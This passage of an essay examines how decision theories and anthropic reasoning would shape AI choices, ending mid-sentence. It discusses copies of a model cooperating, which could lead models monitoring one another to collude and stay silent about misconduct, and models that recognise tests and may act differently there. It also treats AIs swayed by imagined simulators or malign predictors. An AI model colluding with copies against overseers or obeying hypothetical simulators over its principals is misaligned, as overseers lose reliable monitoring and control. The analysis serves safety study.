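Someone can think these puzzles matter for AI without expecting to prove one side right. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, treat them as signs that nobody yet understands good reasoning well enough. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, published by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, records a conversation between his colleagues and staff of the funder Open Philanthropy. In it, Abram Demski says that true ideal rationality should give sound advice to "embedded" agents, which are part of the world they reason about and have limited computing power. He says existing concepts of rationality are "very far from this".

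His colleague Scott Garrabrant, for example, partly believes that an updateless form of EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner, but warns that a real agent that naively pretends to be one can cause a catastrophe. Demski expects better concepts to remove this paradox. He also asks which starting probabilities an updateless agent should use, and whether a realistic agent has any or only a series of partly coherent beliefs.

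MIRI's researchers don't agree on a theory either. Demski considers the choice between CDT and EDT unsettled, along with whether to be updateless. He says nearly everyone who has thought much about it accepts that you control the policy of agents who sufficiently resemble you, but the survey of decision theorists suggests that this consensus doesn't extend far beyond his circle.

Demski also suspects that CDT and EDT differ less than people think once agents learn from experience. If the predictor can predict an agent's choice better than the agent can, followers of both theories will learn to take one box. If the agent can predict it at least as well, the prediction gives her no new information, and followers of both will learn to take two. He concedes that this depends on contentious assumptions about how a follower of CDT learns. It also requires repeated trials, which an agent may never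 get in a rare situation.

### Three kinds of error

Despite these disagreements, people can still identify and correct an error when an agent misapplies a theory that it accepts. Suppose an AI that says it follows EDT faces the version of Newcomb's problem with a $1,001 prize and a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time. If it takes one box because "EDT recommends one-boxing", it has made an arithmetic mistake, since taking two boxes is worth about $1 more under EDT.

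An agent can also apply its theory correctly and lose by its own standards. The EDT thirder in the Sleeping Beauty problem accepts a set of bets that leaves her poorer however the coin lands, even though she wants only money from them. A two-boxer who gets only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem does not lose in this way, because by her standards taking only one box would have been worse.

Finally, an agent can hold a disputed principle, work out its consequences correctly and accept them. For example, someone might take both boxes because CDT recommends it, knowing that she will probably leave with $1,000, or refuse to pay Schwarz's blackmailer because FDT recommends refusing. Holding a disputed principle is an error only if the principle is false, whereas misapplying a theory and losing by one's own standards are errors on every view. A developer who wants to train a disputed principle out of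 an AI therefore has to take a side in the dispute.

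## What a wrong decision theory costs among copies, predictors and distant agents

A developer who has to choose between decision theories can start by asking how much the people relying on each theory would lose if it were wrong. The answer depends on which agents the AI system deals with. Dealings between copies of one model are the most realistic case and the easiest to study. Dealings with civilisations we cannot contact have the highest stakes, but we have no way to observe them.

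### Copies that choose separately

Suppose two copies of a model work for different customers, and each has a result that would save the other copy two minutes. Sharing a result takes one minute, and each copy cares only about its own customer's time. This is a twin prisoner's dilemma, in which each customer gains a minute if both copies share. Copies that follow EDT or FDT share their results, but copies that follow CDT don't.

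If a million such pairs meet every day, the CDT copies waste 2 million minutes a day, or nearly four years of working time. No customer would complain, because every task still gets done. The developer would discover the loss only by comparing these copies with others that share.

CDT is only part of the problem, because the copies also have separate goals. Like Schwarz's caring agents, followers of CDT would share if they wanted to save time for all customers together. A follower of CDT that foresaw the dilemma might also avoid it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, a 2020 paper on weaknesses that opponents could exploit in advanced AI, points out that such an agent would choose to overwrite its own source code beforehand. If it missed that chance, it would still defect.

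The copies don't have to be exact. In the example above, a follower of EDT shares as long as the two copies are more than 75% likely to make the same choice. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to information about similarity. They told nine models to maximise their own points in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o, the oldest, mixed the two choices.

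The researchers then told each model, as a percentage, how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, and went back to defecting above that.

Kundu and colleagues explain the usual pattern with a simple model. Suppose both players initially intend to defect, and b is the chance that the other player switches to cooperating if you do. Switching earns you 2b points on average and defecting earns you 1, so you should switch if b is above 1/2. If each player's cooperation gives the other 3 more points, switching earns you 5b and the threshold falls to 1/5. When the researchers raised the benefits of cooperation, three of the five models they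 retested cooperated almost every time once similarity reached 10–30%.

The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own scores and rarely mentioned the players' joint welfare. At high similarity, up to 96% of it contained "superrational" arguments, which hold that players who reason alike will choose alike. This suggests that the models cooperated for roughly the same reason a follower of EDT would, rather than out of generosity.

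The same models were also easy to fool. In some trials, Kundu and colleagues told them that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which provide no evidence about how anyone will play. Only the DeepSeek and Gemma models identified the score as noise, and when the score was 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. A stranger could therefore show a model a forged score, defect and take 3 points. Cooperating because of such a score is a mistake under both EDT and CDT.

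Models played each other using similarity scores measured from their real answers to a set of questions. They averaged about 1.72 points, 72% of the way from mutual defection to full cooperation, when the questions were moral dilemmas or personality tests. They averaged 1.02 when the questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, because their answers differed so much that they nearly always defected.

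Cooperation among copies may also hurt their users. If one copy has to report another's misconduct, both may do better by staying silent, so defection that wastes time in other settings could be useful to an overseer here. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one language model, warns that models inclined towards EDT may be harder to use as monitors of one another, though other agents may find it easier to cooperate with them.

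### An offer that takes money from followers of CDT

Copies that follow CDT lose even when no one is trying to exploit them, but a predictor could exploit a CDT agent deliberately. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer to leave. Both believe her prediction is 75% accurate.

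The box the buyer takes contains money only if the seller was wrong, so buying loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). A follower of EDT therefore buys nothing, and Oesterheld and Conitzer expect the other theories that favour one-boxing to recommend the same.

A follower of CDT uses the probabilities she had before choosing. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Then:

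- Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂.
- Box 2 is full with probability p₀ + p₁.

These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one box must be at least 50% likely to be full. By her calculation, the expected gain from buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so she buys it. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The seller only has to predict slightly better than chance. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least 0.5 × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05, but on average loses $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.055. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against humans and won 61% more often than it lost.

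In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer misses a large prize but doesn't lose any money she already had. Here the buyer could keep her dollar by walking away, and the seller profits if she doesn't. Other agents therefore have a reason to create this situation, so developers can't assume that it will stay rare. But the loss is easy to notice. A million purchases would lose the AI's owner $250,000, and the owner could forbid the AI to buy boxes.

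Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the average loss into a certain one. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A buyer who follows CDT pays, because she knows that she will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it. She could have kept all her money by refusing both the cancellation and the box.

Defenders of CDT can reply that the buyer should toss a coin. If the seller can't predict the toss, the chosen box is full at least half the time and the buyer gains at least $0.50 on average. But an ordinary follower of CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to picking the box that seems better. The seller can also punish randomising by emptying both boxes when she sees the buyer do it. And if the buyer is a deterministic program whose code the seller has read, the seller can predict its choice perfectly.

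In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the assumption that a follower of CDT should use the probabilities she had before deliberating. As she leans towards box 1, she becomes more confident that it is empty, which makes box 2 look better. If she leans towards buying nothing, both boxes look full. No choice is stable, so Schwarz thinks she should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, the follower of CDT makes a profit on average and does better than a follower of EDT. If the seller can foresee it, Schwarz finds no appeal in buying a box but allows that each option may be neither rationally permitted nor rationally forbidden. An AI whose code is public would often face a seller who can foresee how its indecision will end.

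A developer could also change CDT. An agent that chose a single plan on Monday for both days would not pay the $0.20, because refusing both offers costs nothing. This removes the certain loss but not the average loss, since the agent would still expect to gain by buying a box. An agent could instead consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by its worst result across them. It would buy neither box, since each might well be empty, but it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so a developer could block this trap without giving up two-boxing.

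Theories other than CDT also lose in some cases. Weatherson (2024) observes in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that for almost any pair of theories, someone can construct cases where one does better on average than the other, and he describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. A single losing case is therefore weak evidence about which theory is safer to install. It is more useful to know how much an opponent could take from an agent that uses the theory, and how accurately the opponent would have to predict that agent.

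### XOR blackmail

The best-known trap for followers of EDT comes from Soares and Fallenstein. An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal will happen and predicts perfectly whether the AI would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message, which explains the whole procedure and asks for the money, in exactly two cases:

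- There is no scandal, and the AI would pay.
- There is a scandal, and the AI would refuse.

Philosophers call this XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "one or the other but not both". When the message arrives, a follower of EDT reasons that she loses $100 million if she pays, because there is then no scandal, and $150 million from the scandal if she refuses, so she pays. A follower of CDT refuses because paying doesn't prevent a scandal, and a follower of FDT refuses because her policy affects only the circumstances in which the message arrives.

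The cost of paying is clearest *ex ante*. Suppose 1,000 companies each run such an AI, and scandals occur at the expected rate:

| | Messages received | Scandals | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All pay** | 996 | 4 | 996 × $100 million + 4 × $150 million = $100.2 billion |
| **All refuse** | 4 | 4 | 4 × $150 million = $0.6 billion |

A policy of paying thus costs each company $99.6 million more on average than a policy of refusing, and prevents no scandals.

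This loss would be hard to recognise from experience. Every company that pays avoids a scandal, so it appears to have spent $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. Every company that gets the message and refuses suffers a scandal. Someone who looked only at companies that had received the message would conclude that paying works.

But the trap requires an extremely good predictor. Suppose the researcher predicts correctly with probability a, whether or not there is a scandal. If a follower of EDT gets the message and refuses, the chance of a scandal is

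0.004a ÷ (0.004a + 0.996(1 − a))

When a is 0.99, this is about 28%. Refusing then costs about $43 million on average, so even a follower of EDT refuses. She pays only if the chance is above two-thirds, which requires the researcher to be right more than about 99.8% of the time. The seller of boxes can profit with any accuracy above 50%. XOR blackmail is therefore much harder to carry out, though a single success would bring in far more.

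Defenders of EDT can point out that a follower of EDT would commit herself to refusing if she thought of it before the message came. An updateless version of EDT refuses without any such commitment. Soares and Fallenstein say the tickle defence, which answers the smoking lesion problem, doesn't help here. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, also think Lewis was right to accuse EDT of recommending that people manage the news, though they don't think Newcomb's problem shows it.

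Part of a transcript published by Anthropic gives a little evidence of how a real model responds. Claude Mythos 5 faced this problem with the same sums of money, worked out what each theory recommends, and refused to pay. It also recognised the problem from the literature and recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares favour refusing, so its answer may reflect what it had read more than how it would act with real money. According to a comment in *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card*, the question set used in these tests contains only a few questions of this kind.

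### Cooperation with agents beyond contact

Of the losses described so far, researchers have observed only mutual defection, and only in games played for points. The box and scandal cases are arguments about idealised agents. Where agents can never exchange a signal, nobody could observe a loss, because the other side's choices leave no trace here.

The main argument that such losses matter is evidential cooperation in large worlds, which Caspar Oesterheld set out in 2017. It runs as follows:

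1. The universe is very large, perhaps infinite, and contains many civilisations that we can never contact.
2. Some of them make decisions in much the same way as we do, so our choice is evidence about theirs.
3. They have different values from ours, and each can do things in its own region that the others would value.
4. If we give some weight to their values here, we should expect more of them to give some weight to ours.
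5. If what we gain by our own standards exceeds what we give up, we should cooperate.

The argument relies only on similar agents tending to choose alike, so no one has to check what anyone else does. This differs from a trade in which each side simulates the other and offers one favour in return for another.

Suppose cooperating costs us 4 units of value at home, and each distant civilisation that cooperates produces 0.001 units for us. If there are a million of them and our cooperation makes each 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, the gain under EDT is

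1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 − 4 = 6 units

Under CDT, cooperating loses us 4 units, because nothing we do affects the others. An AI that follows CDT gives up 6 units if EDT is right, and one that follows EDT wastes 4 if CDT is right. Neither AI ever finds out about its mistake. FDT probably recommends cooperating as well, but its supporters have not worked out how it applies to agents who are merely similar.

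Oesterheld guesses that acting on the argument is as valuable to him as a 1.5- to 5-fold increase in resources for himself and similar agents who share his values. The estimate depends on how many such agents exist and how closely their choices match, and nobody can measure either.

It may also be unclear whom to help. Suppose Alice's choices are evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's, but none of these links works in reverse. Supporters think Alice should help Charlie, though it seems natural for her to help Bob, since he is the one she influences. If she helps the person whose choices are evidence about hers, Bob will probably follow the same rule, which means helping Alice.

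### Weak correlations and unknown values

One objection is that our choices may tell us almost nothing about distant agents. In the example above, the gain disappears if cooperating makes each civilisation less than 0.4 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Supporters reply that tiny correlations add up across enough agents. This is convincing if the agents respond roughly independently, since about 10,000 of the million would then change their choice. But the same average could come from a 1% chance that all of them respond and a 99% chance that none do, and cooperating would then almost certainly achieve nothing.

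If a distant superintelligence has already worked out exactly what we will do, its decision may no longer be correlated with ours, because it can treat our choice as a fixed fact. Updateless agents might avoid this problem by choosing as if they had not yet learned what we will do.

We also don't know what distant agents value or what they would count as cooperation. They may have different options from ours and a different idea of what it means to do nothing. Supporters of cooperating with them suggest a general commitment to benefit the combined values of everyone who makes the same commitment, which agents could adopt without having the same options. This gives similar agents something to agree on, but it doesn't tell an AI what to do in a particular situation.

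This kind of ignorance can outweigh every other consideration. One commentator imagines giving a 10% chance to the view that our choices matter in this way. The expected value of some act is between −5 × 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹ if the view is right, and 10²⁰ if it is wrong. Overall, the expected value lies between about −5 × 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰, so we can't tell whether the act is good or bad. Supporters answer that if distant effects are real, ordinary acts have them too, whether or not we take them into account. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the uncertainty applies only to deliberate cooperation, but it doesn't help an AI choose.

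### Threats that depend on a prediction

An agent that takes account of distant agents might also become a target for threats. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the logic with a case where the threat comes from someone nearby. A researcher has a computer virus that would crash the market, costing her and a share-trading AI at least $150 million each. Once she releases it, the AI can stop it only by paying her $100 million within a day. She can predict perfectly whether the AI would pay, and she will release the virus only if she is confident that the AI would.

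Once the virus is out, an AI that follows CDT or EDT pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If she foresaw that the AI would refuse, she wouldn't release it and nobody would lose anything, which is why an updateless agent refuses.

The disposition to pay is what makes the threat worthwhile. Suppose the researcher were less sure of her prediction and cared only about her average profit. If r is the chance that the AI pays, she should release the virus when

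r × $100 million > (1 − r) × $150 million

which is true when r is above 60%. The AI can therefore discourage her by being likely enough to refuse, even if it would sometimes pay. This works only on extorters who respond to predictions. An extorter who has already bound herself to carry out the threat, as agents in a commitment race might, will not be put off.

A distant extorter can't deliver a demand or collect a payment. It would have to predict that an AI here will work out what it wants and comply to prevent some harm in the extorter's own region. A follower of CDT ignores such threats, because nothing she does here can cause the extorter to hold back. A follower of EDT may give in if doing so would be evidence that the extorter holds back. Although both pay the researcher who has the virus, only EDT seems to leave an agent open to threats from beyond contact. An AI that never thinks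 about the extorter can't give in to it, so threatening that AI would be pointless.

### Acausal normalcy

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks people have paid too much attention to frightening deals between pairs of agents. In the usual story, civilisation A simulates civilisation B, which is simulating A, and so on. Critch argues that civilisations could reach agreement with much less computation by reasoning about each other. He also argues that they would do better to look for norms that many others would accept than to bargain with each one separately. He calls the result acausal normalcy.

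A result in logic called Payor's lemma shows how such reasoning can avoid an endless regress. Let x be the statement "A and B both keep the norm", and write □x for "someone can prove x". Suppose A and B provably follow a rule under which they keep the norm if someone can prove that □x implies x. Then:

1. If x is true, then "□x implies x" is true as well, as a matter of simple logic.
2. So if someone can prove x, someone can also prove "□x implies x".
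3. By the rule, that proof leads both to keep the norm. So □x implies x.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof that □x implies x.
5. By the rule, both keep the norm.

Each civilisation must know that the other follows the rule, though it doesn't have to simulate the other. Knowing this is hard when the two can never make contact.

Critch expects many of these norms to be familiar, especially those about respecting boundaries. Just as a visitor should ask before entering someone's home, a civilisation should get another's consent before sending copies of itself into the other's region. Civilisations could also refuse certain kinds of trade. If this is right, an AI that already respected consent would follow many of the norms whatever its decision theory, so a mistake about acausal bargaining would do it less harm.

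Critch doesn't claim to have proved that distant civilisations would agree on these norms, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey them automatically. One reader also doubted that the most powerful civilisations would take part, since one that knows it has no equal has little to gain from an agreement. Critch's argument gives some reason to expect less extortion, but it does not remove the need to decide how an AI should respond to a threat.

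## What wrong anthropic reasoning costs in doomsday, simulation and cosmic-scale choices

An AI with the right decision theory can still choose badly if it works from the wrong probabilities. When hypotheses imply different numbers of observers, SSA and SIA can give odds that differ by a factor of a thousand or a trillion, and some choices with very high stakes depend on those odds.

### The doomsday argument

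Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either humanity dies out fairly soon, after 200 billion people in all, or it lasts long enough for 200 trillion. Leaving aside your own place in the sequence, you think the two equally likely. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, your chance of having any particular birth rank is 1/N if N people ever live. Learning that your rank is near 100 billion therefore changes the odds to

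(1/200 billion) ÷ (1/200 trillion) = 1,000 to 1

in favour of the smaller total. The probability of the long future falls from 50% to about 0.1%. The exact rank doesn't matter, as long as it is below 200 billion.

The physicist Brandon Carter thought of this argument but never published it, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it from 1989. In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott published a version that uses time instead of births. If we are looking at humanity at a random moment in its history, there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of it. Humanity's future is 39 times as long as its past at the 2.5% mark and 1/39 as long at the 97.5% mark. Taking humanity to be 200,000 years old, Gott concluded with 95% confidence that it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

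A follower of SIA takes one more step. She first favours the larger total because it contains more people she might have been, and this exactly offsets the effect of her birth rank:

| | Weight of 200 billion | Weight of 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting odds** | 1 | 1 |
| **SIA, knowing only that she exists** | 1 | 1,000 |
| **SIA, knowing her birth rank** | 1 | 1 |
| **SSA, knowing her birth rank** | 1,000 | 1 |

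*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) defends the extra step with a thought experiment. An experimenter tosses a coin and puts one person in each of ten numbered rooms if it lands heads, or each of a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten. If she drew her subjects at random from a huge pool, you were 100 times more likely to be in the experiment on tails. That cancels the smaller chance of a low room number, so heads and tails are equally likely. But if she had decided to include you however the coin landed, your presence is no evidence about the coin, and your low number makes heads 100 times more likely than tails.

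The doomsday argument treats you like the subject who is guaranteed a place however the coin lands. Olum objects that not everyone can be in that position, because most of the thousand people included on tails would have been left out on heads. Defenders of the self-sampling assumption (SSA) can answer that people don't exist as candidates before they are born. The dispute is over whether people who might have existed but never do should count in the same way as people who do exist.

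Olum also describes a case in which the doomsday argument seems to let people affect whether a star explodes. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would do great damage on Earth without killing everyone. Humanity firmly plans to settle space if the star explodes and to stay home otherwise. Settling space would bring the total number of people to 200 trillion, while staying home would keep it at 200 billion. Under SSA, the weights are 0.9/1,000 for an explosion and 0.1 for no explosion, so the probability of an explosion drops from 90% to about 0.9%.

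A follower of CDT would not adopt the plan in order to stop the explosion, since the plan has no effect on the star. But if she already had the plan for other reasons, she would be just as confident that the star was safe, and might build no shelters. Olum thinks this conclusion is ridiculous, but Bostrom has argued that it is less bad than it looks.

### What a planner would do

Suppose a government asks an AI to choose between two ways of spending the same money. A vaccination programme would save 100,000 people now. A fund would save 10 million people in the distant future, but only if humanity survives that long.

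| | Chance of the long future | Expected lives saved by the fund | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SSA** | 1/1,001 | about 10,000 | Vaccination |
| **SIA** | 1/2 | 5 million | Fund |

If SSA is right, an AI that follows SIA gives up about 90,000 lives in expectation, whereas if SIA is right, an AI that follows SSA gives up 4.9 million. The fund is better whenever the chance of the long future is above 1%, so an AI that is unsure which rule is right and averages their probabilities should choose the fund once its credence in SIA exceeds about 2%. The result would not show whether the AI had chosen well, because early extinction could have been bad luck at even odds.

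The same reasoning applies to much larger projects. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) observes that the doomsday argument would count extremely strongly against widespread interstellar travel. According to Neal, the effect is large even if people only make full use of the solar system. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, points out that the main case for prioritising the distant future depends on our living very early in a civilisation that will become enormous, which SSA makes extremely improbable.

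An AI that rejected the doomsday argument because of SIA might have to accept another argument for doom. We see no sign of other civilisations spreading through space, so some step between dead matter and interstellar settlement must be very hard. Researchers call this step the Great Filter. If it lies behind us, perhaps one suitable planet in a billion produces a civilisation like ours, and most of those go on to settle space. If it lies ahead, perhaps one in a thousand does, and nearly all of those civilisations die out. The second case has a million times as many civilisations at our stage, so SIA multiplies its weight relative to the first by a million.

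### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. As Bostrom and Ćirković tell it in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, physicists have narrowed their search to two theories they consider equally plausible. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will rule out one theory. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely.

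SIA implies this, but SSA leaves the odds even, as long as people with our evidence make up the same share of observers under both theories. Suppose an AI controls the research budget, and relying on the wrong theory would cost $1 trillion. At even odds, the experiment is worth up to $500 billion, because without it the AI has a one in two chance of losing the trillion. At a trillion to one, the experiment is worth about $1, so an AI that follows SIA would cancel it even if it cost only a few dollars.

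Bostrom and Ćirković continue the story with bets on a similar pair of theories. The philosopher will win $1,000 if a test favours the theory with more observers and lose $10,000 if it favours the other. He loses, but the test had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result, so his odds in favour of his theory only fall from a trillion to one to a million to one, and he gladly makes the same bet on a second test. If he loses again, his odds become even and he should stop betting, $20,000 poorer. Two reliable tests are enough to end his confidence in the theory, but he would never have run the first one himself.

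Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the physicists really had reason to consider the theories equally plausible. If we count every philosopher who might make the bet in either universe, nearly all of them win, much as a thirder's bets do well when we count every waking. Carlsmith also thinks we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion, because SSA can be just as presumptuous. Suppose two theories agree about humans, but only one says there are a trillion alien observers for every human. If aliens belong in the reference class, SSA favours the theory without them by about a trillion to one, and an AI that follows SSA would see no point in looking for them.

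### A rule that keeps doomsday and drops the philosopher

A rule need not side with SSA or SIA in both cases for the same reason. Under the rule Brewer and colleagues propose, the number of observers makes no difference in the philosopher's case. A universe with M observers makes it M times more likely that someone has exactly your memories, but your chance of being that person is 1/M. The two factors cancel, so the theories stay at even odds and the physicists should run their experiment.

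Birth rank changes the calculation. Your memories put you near the 100-billionth birth, and only one person can have a given rank, however many people come later. The person at your rank is equally likely to match you in every detail whether history is short or long, so nothing cancels the factor of 1/N. Brewer and colleagues therefore reach the doomsday result of 1,000 to 1. An AI using their rule would fund the experiment and choose the vaccination programme.

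Neal's rule uses only the first factor, which removes the doomsday argument but brings back the presumptuous philosopher problem. Brewer and colleagues illustrate this with a woman who has spent her life in a cell and wonders how often life arises on suitable planets. Her prior is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. Under Neal's rule, her existence makes her 99.9% confident that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Under Brewer and colleagues' rule, she learns only that life is common enough that somebody would exist.

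Their rule also has odd consequences. If a disaster left one person alive and she knew it, she would have to favour hypotheses on which few people had ever lived. Someone born in Monaco who knew nothing else about the sizes of countries would conclude, from a flat prior, that Monaco was probably larger than the United States. Brewer and colleagues accept both results. They argue that any statistical method can mislead people with unusual data, and that in real life such people would have plenty of other evidence to outweigh a "relatively modest" factor of 1/N.

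That defence works better for Monaco than for the future. We can look up the population of the United States, but we have little independent evidence about how many people will live after us, and the factor grows with the size of the future. The result also depends on what we assume about observers in other civilisations. If we count them too, and there are 10¹⁸ of them whatever happens to humanity, the total barely changes with our own future, and the doomsday odds shrink from 1,000 to 1 to about 1.0002 to 1. Brewer and colleagues can keep the larger figure if humanity's share of all observers, rather than the number of other observers, is independent of how long humanity lasts. An AI would have to choose between these assumptions, and no ordinary task would have tested its choice.

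Bostrom and Ćirković reject both the doomsday argument and SIA. They allow the reference class to differ from one observer, or one moment, to the next. If your reference class contains only people who know that they live in this century, the number of people in later centuries doesn't affect your chance of being where you are. But an AI's view of the future then depends on how it draws the class.

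### The simulation argument

In the cases so far, the AI knows roughly where it is and asks how many others there are. It may also be unsure whether its surroundings are real. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that a technologically mature civilisation could run detailed simulations of its own ancestors. By his estimate, simulating the whole mental history of humanity would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴² every second. Let f be the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach that stage, and n the average number of such simulations that each of them runs. If a simulated history contains as many people as a real one, then

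Fraction of people who are simulated = (f × n) ÷ (f × n + 1)

Suppose one civilisation in a thousand gets that far, and those that do run a million simulations each on average. Then f × n is 1,000, and 99.9% of people with experiences like ours are simulated. The fraction is close to 1 unless f × n is small. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation reaches maturity, almost no mature civilisation runs many of these simulations, or nearly everyone like us is simulated. Thomas notes in *Simulation expectation* that this is not an argument that we are simulated, since one of the first two possibilities may be true instead.

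You need a further principle to get from the fraction to a belief about yourself. Bostrom says that if a fraction x of people like you are simulated, and you have no information about which group you belong to, your credence that you are simulated should be x. Similarly, he says, if x per cent of people carry a harmless genetic sequence, your credence that you carry it should be x per cent until you take a test. This principle is weaker than the doomsday argument's premise that you should reason as though you might have lived in any century, even though you know which one you live in. The simulation argument also assumes that a suitable computer program would be conscious.

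For the planner, being simulated mainly reduces the value of the fund. Carlsmith observes that a simulated civilisation is much less likely to have a vast future, because simulating one would take so much computing power. Suppose the AI follows SIA and values the fund at 5 million lives if its world is real and at nothing if it is simulated, while people alive now count equally either way. It should switch to vaccination only if it is more than 98% confident that it is simulated. It should therefore switch if it takes the 99.9% figure literally, but not if it has only a moderate suspicion.

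### An AI that thinks it is in a test

People have no way to count the simulations of their own century, but an AI system's developers may know how many simulated situations it faces, because they build them to see how it behaves. If tests of a rare emergency far outnumber real emergencies, a system that judges by the relative numbers will conclude that it is in a test.

Suppose an AI runs the safety controls at a chemical plant, and there are 10,000 realistic tests of a gas leak for every real leak. If the AI sees signs of a leak that would look the same in a test, the probability that the leak is real is 1/10,001. SSA and SIA hardly differ here, because the tests and the real leak all happen in the same world.

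The AI can shut the plant down or carry on. A shutdown during a test wastes $10,000 of engineers' time. Ignoring a real leak costs $1 billion more than shutting down. The expected costs are:

- **Carry on:** 1/10,001 × $1 billion, or about $100,000.
- **Shut down:** 10,000/10,001 × $10,000, or about $10,000.

The AI should shut the plant down even though it is 99.99% sure that nothing is wrong. If it rounded that figure up to certainty, it would save the engineers a little time but eventually ignore a real leak.

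Shutting down is right as long as there are fewer than 100,000 tests per real leak, which is the ratio of the two losses. With a million tests per leak, carrying on has an expected cost of about $1,000, and the AI should ignore the warning. More testing would then have made the plant less safe. Developers can avoid this by making a shutdown cost nothing in a test, so the AI has no reason to ignore the warning. It also helps if the AI notices a detail that is more common in real leaks. If the detail is 100 times more common in real leaks than in tests, the odds against a real leak fall from a million to one to 10,000 to one, and shutting down is right.

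Anthropic used several methods to measure how often Claude Mythos 5 was aware of being tested. The methods agreed only weakly, but they found high rates of awareness, and higher rates in more suspicious scenarios. A real emergency might look just as suspicious to the model. If so, the tests would be a fair guide to how it would behave in one. Anthropic could not check this because it had no reliable supply of real situations with comparable stakes.

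### Obeying an imagined simulator

An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation has a reason to care what the people running it want. Bostrom raised this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose an AI gives probability s to being in a simulation whose makers will reward it with R units of whatever it values if it follows some rule. If following the rule costs it c units in the real world, it should obey when

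s × R > (1 − s) × c

With s at 10%, R at 50 and c at 2, the left side is 5 and the right side is 1.8, so the AI obeys. Someone could influence a powerful AI by giving it reason to believe in simulators, even if none exist, and its developers might use such a belief to restrain it.

Paul Christiano described a related danger in 2016 for a reasoner that uses the universal prior, which favours short computer programs. Some of those programs describe whole universes in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might work out that the reasoner relies on programs like theirs, and deliberately produce outputs that match its observations. After a long run of accurate predictions, they could supply a false one when it would make the reasoner do something they wanted. Anyone checking the reasoner's forecasts before then would find nothing wrong.

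The main objection is that the AI doesn't know what its simulators want. For every simulator who would reward it for following the rule, there may be another who would reward it for breaking it. If the AI gives the first kind a probability of 5.1% and the second 4.9%, the expected reward for obeying shrinks from 5 units to 0.1, and the AI should ignore both kinds. Another objection to Christiano's version is that a real AI has too little computing power to run programs that contain whole civilisations, though it might still reason about what they would do.

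Cancellation is only a partial defence because it must be almost exact when the rewards are large. If R is 50,000 instead of 50, the same 0.2-percentage-point difference is worth 100 units, and the AI obeys after all.

### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

Any agent that maximises expected value without a limit on how good an outcome can be faces this problem. Suppose a stranger tells the planner that diverting the vaccination money would save 10³⁰ lives in another universe. If the AI gives the story a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the expected benefit is 10¹⁰ lives, so it diverts the money from the 100,000 people who need vaccines. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that any sure benefit is worth less than some tiny chance of a large enough one.

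Observer counts can make the problem worse. Suppose a hypothesis has prior probability p and contains N observers, and that an act would benefit all of them if the hypothesis is true. The payoff then grows with N, and under some rules the probability does too. Relative to other hypotheses, its contribution to the expected value of the act is:

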